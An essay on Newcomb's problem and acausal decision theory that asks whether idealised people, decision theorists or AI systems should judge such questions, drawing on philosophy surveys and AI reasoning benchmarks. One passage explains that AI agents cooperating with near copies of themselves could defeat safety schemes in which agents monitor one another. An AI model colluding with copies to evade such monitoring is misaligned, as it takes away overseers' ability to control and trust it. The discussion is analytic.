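# Who Is Best Placed to Judge Acausal Questions: Idealised People, Decision Theorists or AI Systems?

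## What is an acausal question, and what would it take to judge one well?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most of its problems involve uncertainty about what an act will cause. A smaller, stranger group involves acts that are evidence about things they don't influence. Suppose you have a twin in a distant city who thinks exactly as you do, and you both face the same choice today. You don't communicate, but you can infer a good deal about your twin's decision from your own. Should that affect what you decide?

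An acausal question is a question about what to do, or about which decision theory to use, whose answer depends on a link of this kind. Some philosophers hold that your choice is merely evidence about the other event, and others that your choice in some sense settles it, but everyone agrees that your choice doesn't cause the event in the ordinary way. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969. People who design AI systems have joined the argument more recently, largely because software, unlike people, often runs in many copies.

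### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that began the argument, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You know that a being has often correctly predicted the choices of people like you, and as far as you know it has never wrongly predicted yours. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). You also know that yesterday the being put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

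| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor acted yesterday, so nothing you do now will change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you come out $1,000 ahead, so you don't need an opinion about which case you are in. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning.

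The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever way you choose. If you take one box, you can expect 1,000,000p dollars. If you take both, you get the visible $1,000 for certain, plus the million in the event that the predictor got you wrong, which comes to 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

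1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

The threshold is barely better than a coin toss, so an observant friend might be a good enough predictor for the puzzle. The LessWrong post *The expected value approach to Newcomb's problem* derives the same 50.05% and dismisses the dominance argument as a bet that the predictor will err. I think most two-boxers would rightly find that unfair, because a two-boxer can be quite sure that the opaque box is empty and still prefer $1,000 to nothing.

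The two sides disagree about when dominance reasoning is legitimate. Everyone accepts that it sometimes fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning works only if the possible states of the world are independent of the act, and "independent" has two meanings here. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, requiring that the act have no causal influence on the states leads to one theory of rational choice, and requiring that it be no evidence about them leads to another. The exam case meets neither requirement. Newcomb's problem meets only the first, since your choice has no influence on what is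 in the opaque box but is excellent evidence about it.

### Three ways of evaluating an act

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the merit of an act depends on what it would cause. A CDT agent facing the boxes starts with some probability q that the million is there. Because the act has no influence on q, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity that such an agent maximises as E[U | do(act), observations]. This is the expected utility, given what the agent has observed, if someone intervened from outside to set the act. The "do" means that the act no longer depends on the habits of thought that would normally produce it,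 so the act is not evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the "do". An EDT agent maximises E[U | act, observations], which is how good it expects the outcome to be on learning that it has performed the act. It can therefore reason backwards from the act to the kind of agent who would perform it, and from there to the prediction and the money. This calculation gave p > 0.5005.

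Causalists object that this amounts to managing the news. In their favourite case, the smoking lesion, a genetic lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then bad news, so a simple application of EDT counts against it, although abstaining protects nobody. Most people find that absurd. Defenders of EDT usually reply that a person who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it, so the correlation disappears at the moment of choice. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply covers every case of this type.

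A newer family of theories changes what the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the predictor modelled you, the same function ran in its model yesterday and runs in your head today, and both runs must give the same output. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* describes the corresponding picture of the world, in which both the prediction and your act depend on a logical fact about whether your algorithm returns "one-box". The agent chooses as though it were choosing that fact, so it takes one box.

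Functional decision theory (FDT) also has the peculiarity, shared with the closely related updateless decision theory (UDT), that the agent doesn't use its observations to choose its decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for FDT, E[U | do(decision rule)], leaves them out. The agent picks the rule that does best overall, judged from before it saw anything, and follows that rule even after it has seen what situation it is in. UDT applies the same idea to policies, which are complete plans for what to do on each possible observation.

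Making both boxes transparent shows the effect. The predictor now fills the second box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose you see the million in it. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about what the box contains, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. An FDT agent leaves the thousand behind, because agents who follow that rule are the ones who find the box full. Critics consider this a reductio of FDT, since the agent turns down money it can plainly see, while supporters consider it the whole attraction of the theory.

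### From boxes to copies, and from copies to strangers

One obvious way to predict your choice is to build a replica of you, put it in front of replica boxes and watch what it does. The boxes then hardly matter, and the problem is about you and someone who decides as you do.

The twin prisoner's dilemma makes this explicit. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the twin version, your opponent is an exact or near copy of you. A CDT agent defects, since its choice has no effect on the twin. An EDT agent cooperates, since its cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates as well. An FDT agent also cooperates, since it treats the twin's choice as another output of the same function that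 produces its own. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, noticed in the late 1970s that this is a Newcomb problem for each player.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both | take one | take one |
| Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes | take both | take both | take one |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

The same inequality covers all these cases. Suppose you lose c by cooperating and gain b if the other party cooperates. Let Δ be the probability you assign to their cooperating if you cooperate, minus the probability you assign to it if you don't. Under EDT, you should cooperate when Δ × b > c, or Δ > c/b. With an exact copy, Δ is 1, so you should cooperate whenever b is larger than c. In Newcomb's problem, c is the $1,000 you leave behind, b is the $1 million, and Δ is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the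 predictor's accuracy. Setting 2p − 1 > 0.001 again gives p > 0.5005. A CDT agent replaces Δ with zero in all these cases, so it never accepts the loss of c.

The formula does not include distance. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a universe in two halves, with a double of himself in the other half who does whatever he does. Leslie (1991) called the relation between their actions "quasi-causing". He granted that it isn't true causation but held that it guarantees results just as well. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone in the right way in his own half.

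Acausal trade extends this reasoning to agents who are not copies of each other. They cannot interact, but they act in ways that benefit both, each relying on a prediction of what the other does. For example, one civilisation might care most about things that last but have plenty of room and little time, while another cares most about things that are vast but has plenty of time and little room. They can never exchange signals, yet each could do a great deal for the other's goal while giving up little of its own. If each can work out that agents like the other probably exist, what they would want, and that they reason about the exchange in the same way, then each has some grounds to expect that if it is generous, agents like the other are too.

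The usual objection is that either party would do better to cheat at the last moment, and the usual reply is that a partner who can predict you can predict that too. The reply won't persuade a causal decision theorist, for the same reason that they favour the dominance argument over the expected value argument. The difficulty of estimating Δ seems to me a more serious problem in practice. We know that Δ is 1 for an exact copy, but for an alien whose existence we have only inferred, we have to multiply a guess about whether it exists by a guess about how its choices line up with ours, and it is hard to say what would make either guess a good one. EDT and FDT agents could therefore agree about the principle and still have no idea what to do on some acausal questions.

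### Why a designer might postpone the answer

For people, this is mostly hypothetical, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code and weights (the numbers that training produces). Some AI safety proposals also have several agents monitor one another, in the hope that none will trust the others enough to collude. Agents that cooperate with their near copies could make such a scheme fail. A designer therefore has reason to care which decision theory a system follows, but has no agreed theory to give it.

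One way out is to leave the question open and have the system defer to a better answer later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed this in *Indirect decision theory*. The designer tells the system to rank each act by how good the designer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This avoids having to define the act's expected utility, which would require choosing between the theories. The dispute between CDT and its rivals is left to that reflection, which may not settle it. In the meantime, the system works from its best estimate of what the reflection would conclude, and acts cautiously where it is unsure.

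Christiano argues that the imagined reflection need only be as wise as the AI itself, even if it can't foresee the consequences of every act, because the AI can't be guided by consequences it can't anticipate. He is less sure what would happen if a different quantity replaced expected utility. A real system may not work by scoring acts one at a time, and "maximise expected utility" may be a principle that holds its parts together, in which case the change could have effects that are hard to foresee. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume.

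Postponing judgment also doesn't keep the system neutral, because it has to act in the meantime and its training gives it leanings whether or not anyone chose them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how the language model Kimi K2.6 became somewhat more sympathetic to causal decision theory after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in games resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma.

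And a designer who defers has to say to whom. There are three obvious candidates.

Idealised people are ordinary people as they would be with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning. Letting them judge is appealing because the verdict would still in some sense be ordinary people's own. But nobody can consult them, and they might not agree with one another.

Decision theorists already exist and know the arguments and the standard mistakes, but they disagree with each other. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection on the subject, Spencer cites a survey in which the philosophers who took a side favoured taking both boxes by about 60 to 40.

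AI systems are the newest candidate. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to argument. The AIs would first have to be free of hidden motives, good at philosophy, coherent in their preferences, unwilling to lock in their present values, far more intelligent than people and proven on smaller decisions. The essay is about moral questions in general, but its argument also applies to acausal ones.

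The candidates overlap. In Christiano's proposal, an AI estimates the verdict of an idealised person. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are no moral facts, the AIs should follow a compromise among the theories that ideally reflective humans would reach.

### Four meanings of competence

Competence at acausal questions can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others. This complicates the natural approach of choosing the most competent candidate.

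The most modest standard is getting capability questions right. These questions concern Newcomb-like problems, and all decision theorists would accept the same answers to them. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.01% of the time, EDT recommends taking both boxes, because 0.5001 is below the threshold for taking only one. A committed causal decision theorist can work that out as well as anyone. The research group Epoch AI describes DTBench, a test built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with 407 such questions in multiple-choice form. A second expert independently checked every answer, and the strongest language models now get nearly all of them right.

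The same test also has 130 attitude questions, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The answers depend on which decision theory you accept. Researchers can record whether a reply agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither, but they can't mark it right or wrong, and Epoch AI leaves these questions out of the accuracy score.

Judging well can also mean being a good judge of arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions "conceptual" when they have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method, but debate can still make progress on them. They think it is easier and less contentious to evaluate an argument about such a question than to evaluate a conclusion. One of their examples purports to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true;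 therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three raters gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic's objection, that calling all her beliefs true already amounts to a claim about what people ought to do, scored 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters could agree about both objections without agreeing on whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is".

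People won't always agree so easily, and the authors concede that the ratings are still somewhat subjective. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of AI reasoning that includes a later, larger version of the dataset. One researcher rated nearly all of that version's 1,461 arguments. Because human ratings are noisy, the team expects even an ideal judge to score about 85 out of 100. A high score means that a judge's ratings resemble those of a few thoughtful people. That is useful to know, but someone who thinks those people underrate the dominance argument has reason to discount the score.

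Competence might also mean holding consistent views. The same index includes a test that puts related questions to separate instances of a model and compares the replies. If a model thinks A is less probable than A and B together, it has made a mistake, whatever A and B are. Constraints this elementary don't favour any decision theory, but they only show that answers conflict, not which answer to give up. Someone who always two-boxes and always defects against copies may be perfectly consistent, and so may someone who always one-boxes and always cooperates with them. Stronger constraints can favour one decision theory over another. For example, UDT is built around sticking to the plan that looked best before you knew what you know now, while some philosophers think your earlier self has no such authority over you.

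In the most ambitious sense, judging acausal questions well means eventually arriving at the right decision theory. This is the ability a designer would most want in a judge, but there is no agreed way to test for it.

One way to judge answers to Newcomb's problem is to see who ends up with more money, but philosophers dispute whether this is a fair test. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that the predictor has played the game 100 times without an error, so everyone who took both boxes got only $1,000. Philosophers call the appeal to these winnings the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Two-boxers answer that the comparison is unfair because the one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the two-boxers were choosing between nothing and $1,000. Among people who faced the same box contents, they say, two-boxers always get $1,000 more.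 Arif Ahmed replies that opportunities should be measured by what the agents themselves could expect given their intentions, and that by this measure everyone had equal opportunities and the one-boxers did better. Spencer objects that you could then improve people's opportunities, in Ahmed's sense, just by deluding them.

Causalists face problems too. Spencer describes a game in which you may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, where a reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expects you not to take. An agent who thinks the boxes equally likely to hold the money values each at $50, so according to CDT they should take a box. People who take a box almost always get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. Causalists can't complain here that the two groups had unequal opportunities. This seems to me a better argument against CDT than Newcomb's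 problem, though it doesn't directly support one-boxing.

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue more generally in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that you can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because people disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) points out that the causalist James Joyce writes that CDT "has it right" in Newcomb's problem, while the critics Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares write that CDT gets it wrong, and neither side says what the standard is. Sjölander proposes judging a theory by how well a population would do if everyone in it had to follow that theory. This standard is clear, and it would help if more authors were as explicit. But a committed causalist can ask why the results of a policy for everyone should tell one person what to choose in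 Newcomb's problem.

This is why agreement with a favoured theory is a poor measure of skill. An exam that marked one-boxing as correct would fail Joyce, who wrote one of the standard books on CDT, and pass a student who took one box because they believed that choosing it makes the money appear. It would be interesting if skilled reasoners favoured one theory, but we would first need to measure their skill in some other way. We would then need to ask whether the skill led them to the theory or whether they got both from the same teachers.

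There may be no right theory to find. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language, where people can have better or worse reasons without disagreeing about a fact. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't insist on a fact either, and think we can reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics. Christiano's proposal would still make sense on this view, since it refers only to what a particular person would conclude on reflection. But if two people would reach different theories on reflection, and neither would be making a mistake, the designer can't decide which of them to ask by comparing their competence as judges.

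## Do specialists in decision theory judge better than other philosophers?

Nozick wrote in 1969 that he had tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly on which answer was right. Spencer quotes Nozick's remark that each half thought the other was "just being silly". A designer who wants to leave acausal questions to experts would hope that specialists in decision theory do better. They do agree more, since about three in four take both boxes. It is harder to tell whether they agree because they understand the problem better or because they learned the answer from one another.

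### Two surveys of philosophers

The best figures come from surveys that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. For the 2009 survey, described in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013), they wrote to all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. The departments were all strong in analytic philosophy, and nearly all were in English-speaking countries. The question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", with no description of the case. Respondents could accept or lean toward either answer, or choose an alternative such as "agnostic/undecided", "there is no fact of the matter" or "insufficiently familiar with the issue".

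On Newcomb's problem, 31.4% of respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. The remaining 47.4% were counted as "other", including 23.5% who said they didn't know the problem well enough, 13.3% who were undecided and 4.7% who skipped the question.

Bourget and Chalmers widened the target population for the later survey and raised the number of questions from 30 to 100 (*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). The 1,785 respondents came from many smaller departments as well as the famous ones, and they could now endorse more than one answer. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives 39% for two boxes and 31% for one. These are percentages of 1,071 people, because the count leaves out the 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, more than were left out for any other main question.

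Most of the rise in the published figures for one-boxing, from 21% in 2009 to 31% in 2020, comes from a change in which respondents are counted. If we exclude those who were unfamiliar with the problem or skipped the question from the 2009 figures, as the 2020 figures do, one box rises to about 30% and two boxes to about 44%. The new option of endorsing several answers added only about half a point to each side. The table counts all groups the 2020 way, except that the 31 decision theorists of 2009 include four who took neither side for whatever reason.

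| Group | People counted | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 2009 | 90 | 44% | 39% | 47% |
| Faculty, 2009 | about 670 | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| Faculty, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Faculty, 2020, departments like those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |
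| Decision theorists, 2020, departments like those of 2009 | 22 | 23% | 73% | 76% |

PhilPapers tells readers not to compare the main 2020 results with those of 2009, because the populations and rules differ. It offers separate figures for such comparisons, covering similar departments, the same departments and the same people, and counting only respondents who gave a single answer. The table's rows for similar departments use a slightly looser count, but they suggest that faculty views hardly changed after a decade of further argument, going from 30% and 44% to 28% and 43%. Two-boxing looks more popular among decision theorists than it was, but the later group included only 22 of them, so the change would disappear if two or three had answered differently.

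The small sample also limits what we can say about specialists in general. With 48 respondents, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way (60% to 86%). That margin assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers note that the 2009 respondents may have leaned towards analytic philosophy or towards the editors' own views.

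Even so, decision theorists probably do differ from their colleagues. Among those who took a side in 2009, 70% of decision theorists chose two boxes, compared with 59% of other philosophers, but with only 27 specialists, that difference could easily have been chance. In 2020, the figures were 78% and about 54%, a gap too wide for chance to be a good explanation. Smaller differences between fields deserve less attention. In the leading departments, for example, only ancient philosophy and aesthetics preferred one box, by seven people to five and four to three respectively.

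The undergraduates were volunteers who found the 2009 survey online, and 114 of the 217 didn't know the problem. Forty of the others chose one box and 35 chose two. The survey didn't track the same people over time, and most undergraduates never become philosophers, so the table doesn't show whether students start out evenly divided and move towards two boxes as they learn more.

### What the specialists understand

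There is a good case for deferring to decision theorists. Two in five philosophers in the 2020 survey gave no usable answer, mostly because they didn't know the problem. Decision theorists know the published arguments on both sides and have had their own attempts criticised by equally knowledgeable people.

Specialists also avoid the most common misreading of Newcomb's problem, that two-boxers hope to trick the predictor. Several readers suggest this explanation below the LessWrong post *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, but one reply points out that it can't explain the academic majority. James Joyce, for example, describes the problem in his book on CDT much as a one-boxer would, and agrees that a causal decision theorist who could change their own character in advance would want to become a one-boxer. Someone who expected to fool the predictor would have no reason to want that.

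They also don't seem to have an exaggerated idea of free will. Carl Shulman, in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, notes that decision theorists are more likely than other philosophers to think that free will is compatible with determinism and that the mind is physical. In 2020, two-thirds of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity favoured the psychological view, on which you survive wherever your mental life continues. So they should find it easy to believe that a machine could predict them, or that a copy of them would think as they do, but they still take both boxes.

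Specialists also separate questions that beginners run together. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. They argued that it is better to be committed to one-boxing, and after some discussion many agreed that this reasoning also applies when both boxes are transparent, where EDT says to take both. A decision theorist would ask whether they meant the best commitment to have made beforehand or the best thing to do now. Causalists can agree with the students about the commitment. Supporters of FDT would say that the students were right and that the experts are wrong to draw this distinction. Whoever is right, survey respondents who choose one box may not be rejecting the causalists' theory of choice.

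Shulman suggests another reason why votes are an imperfect guide to theories. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. EDT then rates taking one box $979,000 better than taking both, and CDT rates it $1,000 worse. If you give EDT a probability of x and weigh the two verdicts by how likely each theory is to be correct, you should take one box when

979,000x > 1,000(1 − x),

which needs x to be only about 0.1%. A causal decision theorist with very slight doubts might therefore leave the thousand behind. This assumes that a dollar at stake according to one theory counts the same as a dollar at stake according to the other, which is debatable. But it does mean that a two-boxing specialist is either extremely sure of CDT, or unwilling to hedge in this way, or answering the question of which act the correct theory recommends.

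### How much the majority proves

If specialists reached their views independently, their majority would be overwhelming evidence. If each had a 60% chance of being right, for example, every vote for two boxes would multiply the odds in favour of that answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every vote for one box would divide them by 1.5. In 2020 about 35 decision theorists chose two boxes and 10 chose one, so together their votes would multiply the odds by 1.5^25, or about 25,000.

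Nobody believes this, and Shulman's post contains a good reason not to. In a 2012 survey by LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, 726 readers chose one box and 78 chose two. The same calculation applied to these readers would make one-boxing a certainty. Both results can't be right, so the members of at least one group must share errors as well as insights.

Shulman himself favours one box, but he takes the experts' disagreement as a reason to re-examine his view. He explains the LessWrong figures partly by noting that readers there have less philosophical training on average than professionals, and that nearly all the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. In a further poll, most respondents said they were at least 99% confident in taking one box, even though most experts disagree with them. Some of the replies add that Yudkowsky's forceful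 arguments had persuaded people, or that the forum attracts people who already think this way. Shulman also thinks there were real arguments for the view. Computer scientists had studied programs that can read one another's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and he guesses that new graduate students who read this work would move somewhat towards one-boxing, though he doubts they would come anywhere near favouring it nine to one.

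This explanation should apply to specialists as well as amateurs, since a student of decision theory in a philosophy department also meets the problem through particular teachers and a particular reading list. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers know which way their colleagues lean on this question. When asked to guess the share of two-boxers among those with a view, they said 60.0% on average, and the true figure was 59.6%. An ambitious student who knows the majority view can still reject it, but also knows which position needs more defending. Philosophers who identified with David Lewis, who wrote one of the standard defences of CDT, scored slightly higher on a cluster of answers that included two-boxing. However, the correlation was only 0.14 and the cluster changed with the method of analysis, so this is weak evidence of his influence.

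Selection may matter as much as training. In the same survey, among philosophers who took a side on the existence of God, 87% of those outside the philosophy of religion were atheists, but only 21% of those who specialised in it were. The obvious explanation is that religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Decision theory is a milder case, since few students arrive at university already committed to two-boxing. Still, a student who finds the dominance argument compelling has a reason to specialise, to work out why such a good argument leaves people poorer, while one who finds it silly may well study something else. The correlation with theism that gives Shulman's post its title is consistent with this kind of selection but doesn't prove it. Most theists with a view take one box and most atheists take two, but the correlation is only 0.125, so you can infer very little about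 any one person's choice from their religion.

Experts in other fields, such as weather forecasting, find out from events when they are wrong. In decision theory, one-boxers and two-boxers agree about who will leave with the million, so neither side would learn anything from a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists do get feedback from referees, who can catch an invalid step or a misdescribed case. This feedback presumably makes them good at capability questions, but they can't learn from it whether they started from the right principle.

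Experiments on other philosophical problems give some idea of how much expertise helps without such feedback. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, as well as which general principles they later endorsed. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tested trolley cases and a choice between public health programmes whose outcomes were described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Philosophers were no less susceptible to bias than other academics. Making them pause to think about other ways of describing the case didn't help, and those who claimed expertise on the issue did no better.

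Those were moral cases, and someone who has defended two-boxing in print for twenty years is unlikely to switch because of the order of questions in a questionnaire. The results weaken one reason for trusting specialists, that training corrects the intuitions they start from. Specialists may still be better at working out what follows from those intuitions, and most of the evidence for their skill concerns this ability.

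So the majority view among specialists should probably move an undecided person somewhat towards two-boxing, since it would be strange if years of study gave no advantage at all. But a designer can't assume that the remaining fifth or so have failed to understand the arguments. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the modern form of evidential decision theory, knew the causalists' arguments as well as anyone, and Arif Ahmed has written a book against them.

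### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Even these specialists disagree about one argument for one-boxing. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers each face a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Of the one-boxers, 990 get $1,000,000 and 10 get nothing. Of the two-boxers, 990 get $1,000 and 10 get $1,001,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is the smarter choice.

Two-boxers accept every number here but, as Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, deny that one-boxers do better because they choose better. If we group people by what their boxes contain, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead in each group. They are still far behind overall because most of them are in the group with less money, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. When comparing medical treatments, we would usually want to compare patients who were equally ill to begin with, and two-boxers think the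 same applies here because the money was in place before anyone chose. One-boxers reply that a patient's choice of treatment is usually weaker evidence of how ill they were than a player's choice is of what the boxes contain. They add that players can choose their group only by choosing how many boxes to take. Causalists will answer that players can't choose their group that way either.

In the short play *Newcomb University*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2019) makes both positions look as bad as possible. A visitor, Ms Neutra, tours a university where Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans whoever approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it gives a shock when touched and a slightly worse one when not. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody when touched and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better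 whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every one and gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody, and children, cats and first-year students walk past unharmed.

Professor Evidentia avoids the outlets, but she wants to give Neutra a painful shock for Neutra's own good. Last week a device predicted whether she would, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty such shocks. Evidentia doesn't know what happened, and she reasons that Neutra will have had one shock in total if Evidentia shocks her and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers getting no shocks last week and tries to tell her. Evidentia covers her ears, because learning whether Neutra was shocked last week would persuade her not to go ahead, whatever the answer, and the device would probably have predicted that and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

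Neutra thinks they are both mad. The professors point out that their problems differ only in superficial details, so anyone who calls one of them irrational has to side with the other. Elga agrees. He conjectures that these details mislead us in at least one of the two cases, perhaps because we can't help suspecting that the outlets are ordinary, so he doesn't conclude that CDT and EDT are both wrong. A full defence of either theory would therefore have to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results make it hard to assume that specialists are unaffected by such details.

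Causalists have a further reply, which Elga includes in his notes. Causey may well be foolish for working in that building, or for failing to become someone who leaves outlets alone. Causalists can accept this criticism of his career and character, because CDT implies only that, given who he is and the prediction already made, he does better to touch the outlet in front of him. One-boxers find this exasperating, because they think causalists concede the argument if their own theory recommends becoming someone who ignores it.

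Evidentialists can't press that point too hard, since they have the same trouble with transparent boxes. A good predictor rarely shows them a million, so FDT agents could ask them why they aren't rich. But FDT agents, who are one-boxers, lose in a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, where people disposed to take both boxes do better than people disposed to take one. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched than the original, and that we can't say which disposition does better without knowing which case we are more likely to meet.

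The natural response is that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. One reply to Shulman's post proposes that in a fair problem, the payoff may depend on what you decide but not on how you reach the decision. By this standard, a predictor may punish everyone who takes two boxes, but may not inspect your code and punish you for being a CDT agent while sparing another agent who makes the same choice. This is clearer than most appeals to fairness, but it doesn't settle the argument with the causalist, who can propose that a fair payoff depends only on what your act causes. Newcomb's problem itself would then be unfair.

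### Is the dispute narrowing?

One way to end the quarrel would be to show that EDT, properly applied, also recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) revives a project of this kind, which began with the "tickle" defence, the evidentialists' reply to the smoking lesion case. Ellery Eells proposed that a thoughtful agent always has something equivalent to the smoker's urge. On his account, if you are rational, whatever allowed the predictor to foresee your choice must work through your beliefs and desires. Once you know what those are, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the boxes, so EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

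Brian Skyrms found a gap in this by asking how an agent would reach that self-knowledge. An agent might begin undecided and keep adjusting the probability that they will take both boxes, raising it when that act looks better and lowering it when it looks worse. Let d be the probability that the million is there if they take one box, minus the probability that it is there if they take both. Then EDT favours two boxes only when 1,000,000d is less than 1,000, or d < 0.001. At the start d is large, so the agent moves towards taking one box. As they become surer of what they will do, their choice gives them less evidence about the million, and d shrinks. When d reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and the agent stops. If they moved any further towards one box, taking both would look better and they would move back. They end up nearly certain to take one box, so deliberation has not led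 them to the causalist's answer. For instance, if d is 0.8 when the agent is evenly torn and shrinks in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of taking both, they settle at a q of about 0.03%.

Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and describes plausible ways of deliberating that don't get stuck like this. An evidentialist who deliberates in one of these ways takes both boxes. Huttegger calls the proposal modest because the theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, but he thinks they agree more widely than people had supposed.

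If he is right, the theories differ less, but only because evidential theory then also recommends taking both boxes, as causal theory does. Evidentialists such as Ahmed, who think that taking one box is correct, have no reason to welcome this. The agents in these models also have no limits on how long they can think or how well they can know themselves, so it is unclear how much the result helps a real person who still has some doubt about their own motives.

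In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal seems optimistic about ending the debate. He blames fifty-seven years without a consensus on the habit of discussing the problem in the abstract. EDT favours one box even when predictions are only slightly better than chance, so Neal describes facilities in which a predictor could predict well enough from ordinary statistical patterns in people's backgrounds. He argues that it is rational to take both boxes there, and hopes that readers will agree once they see how the prediction works. He also offers a simpler, impersonal version of the problem, intended to connect it with everyday causal reasoning.

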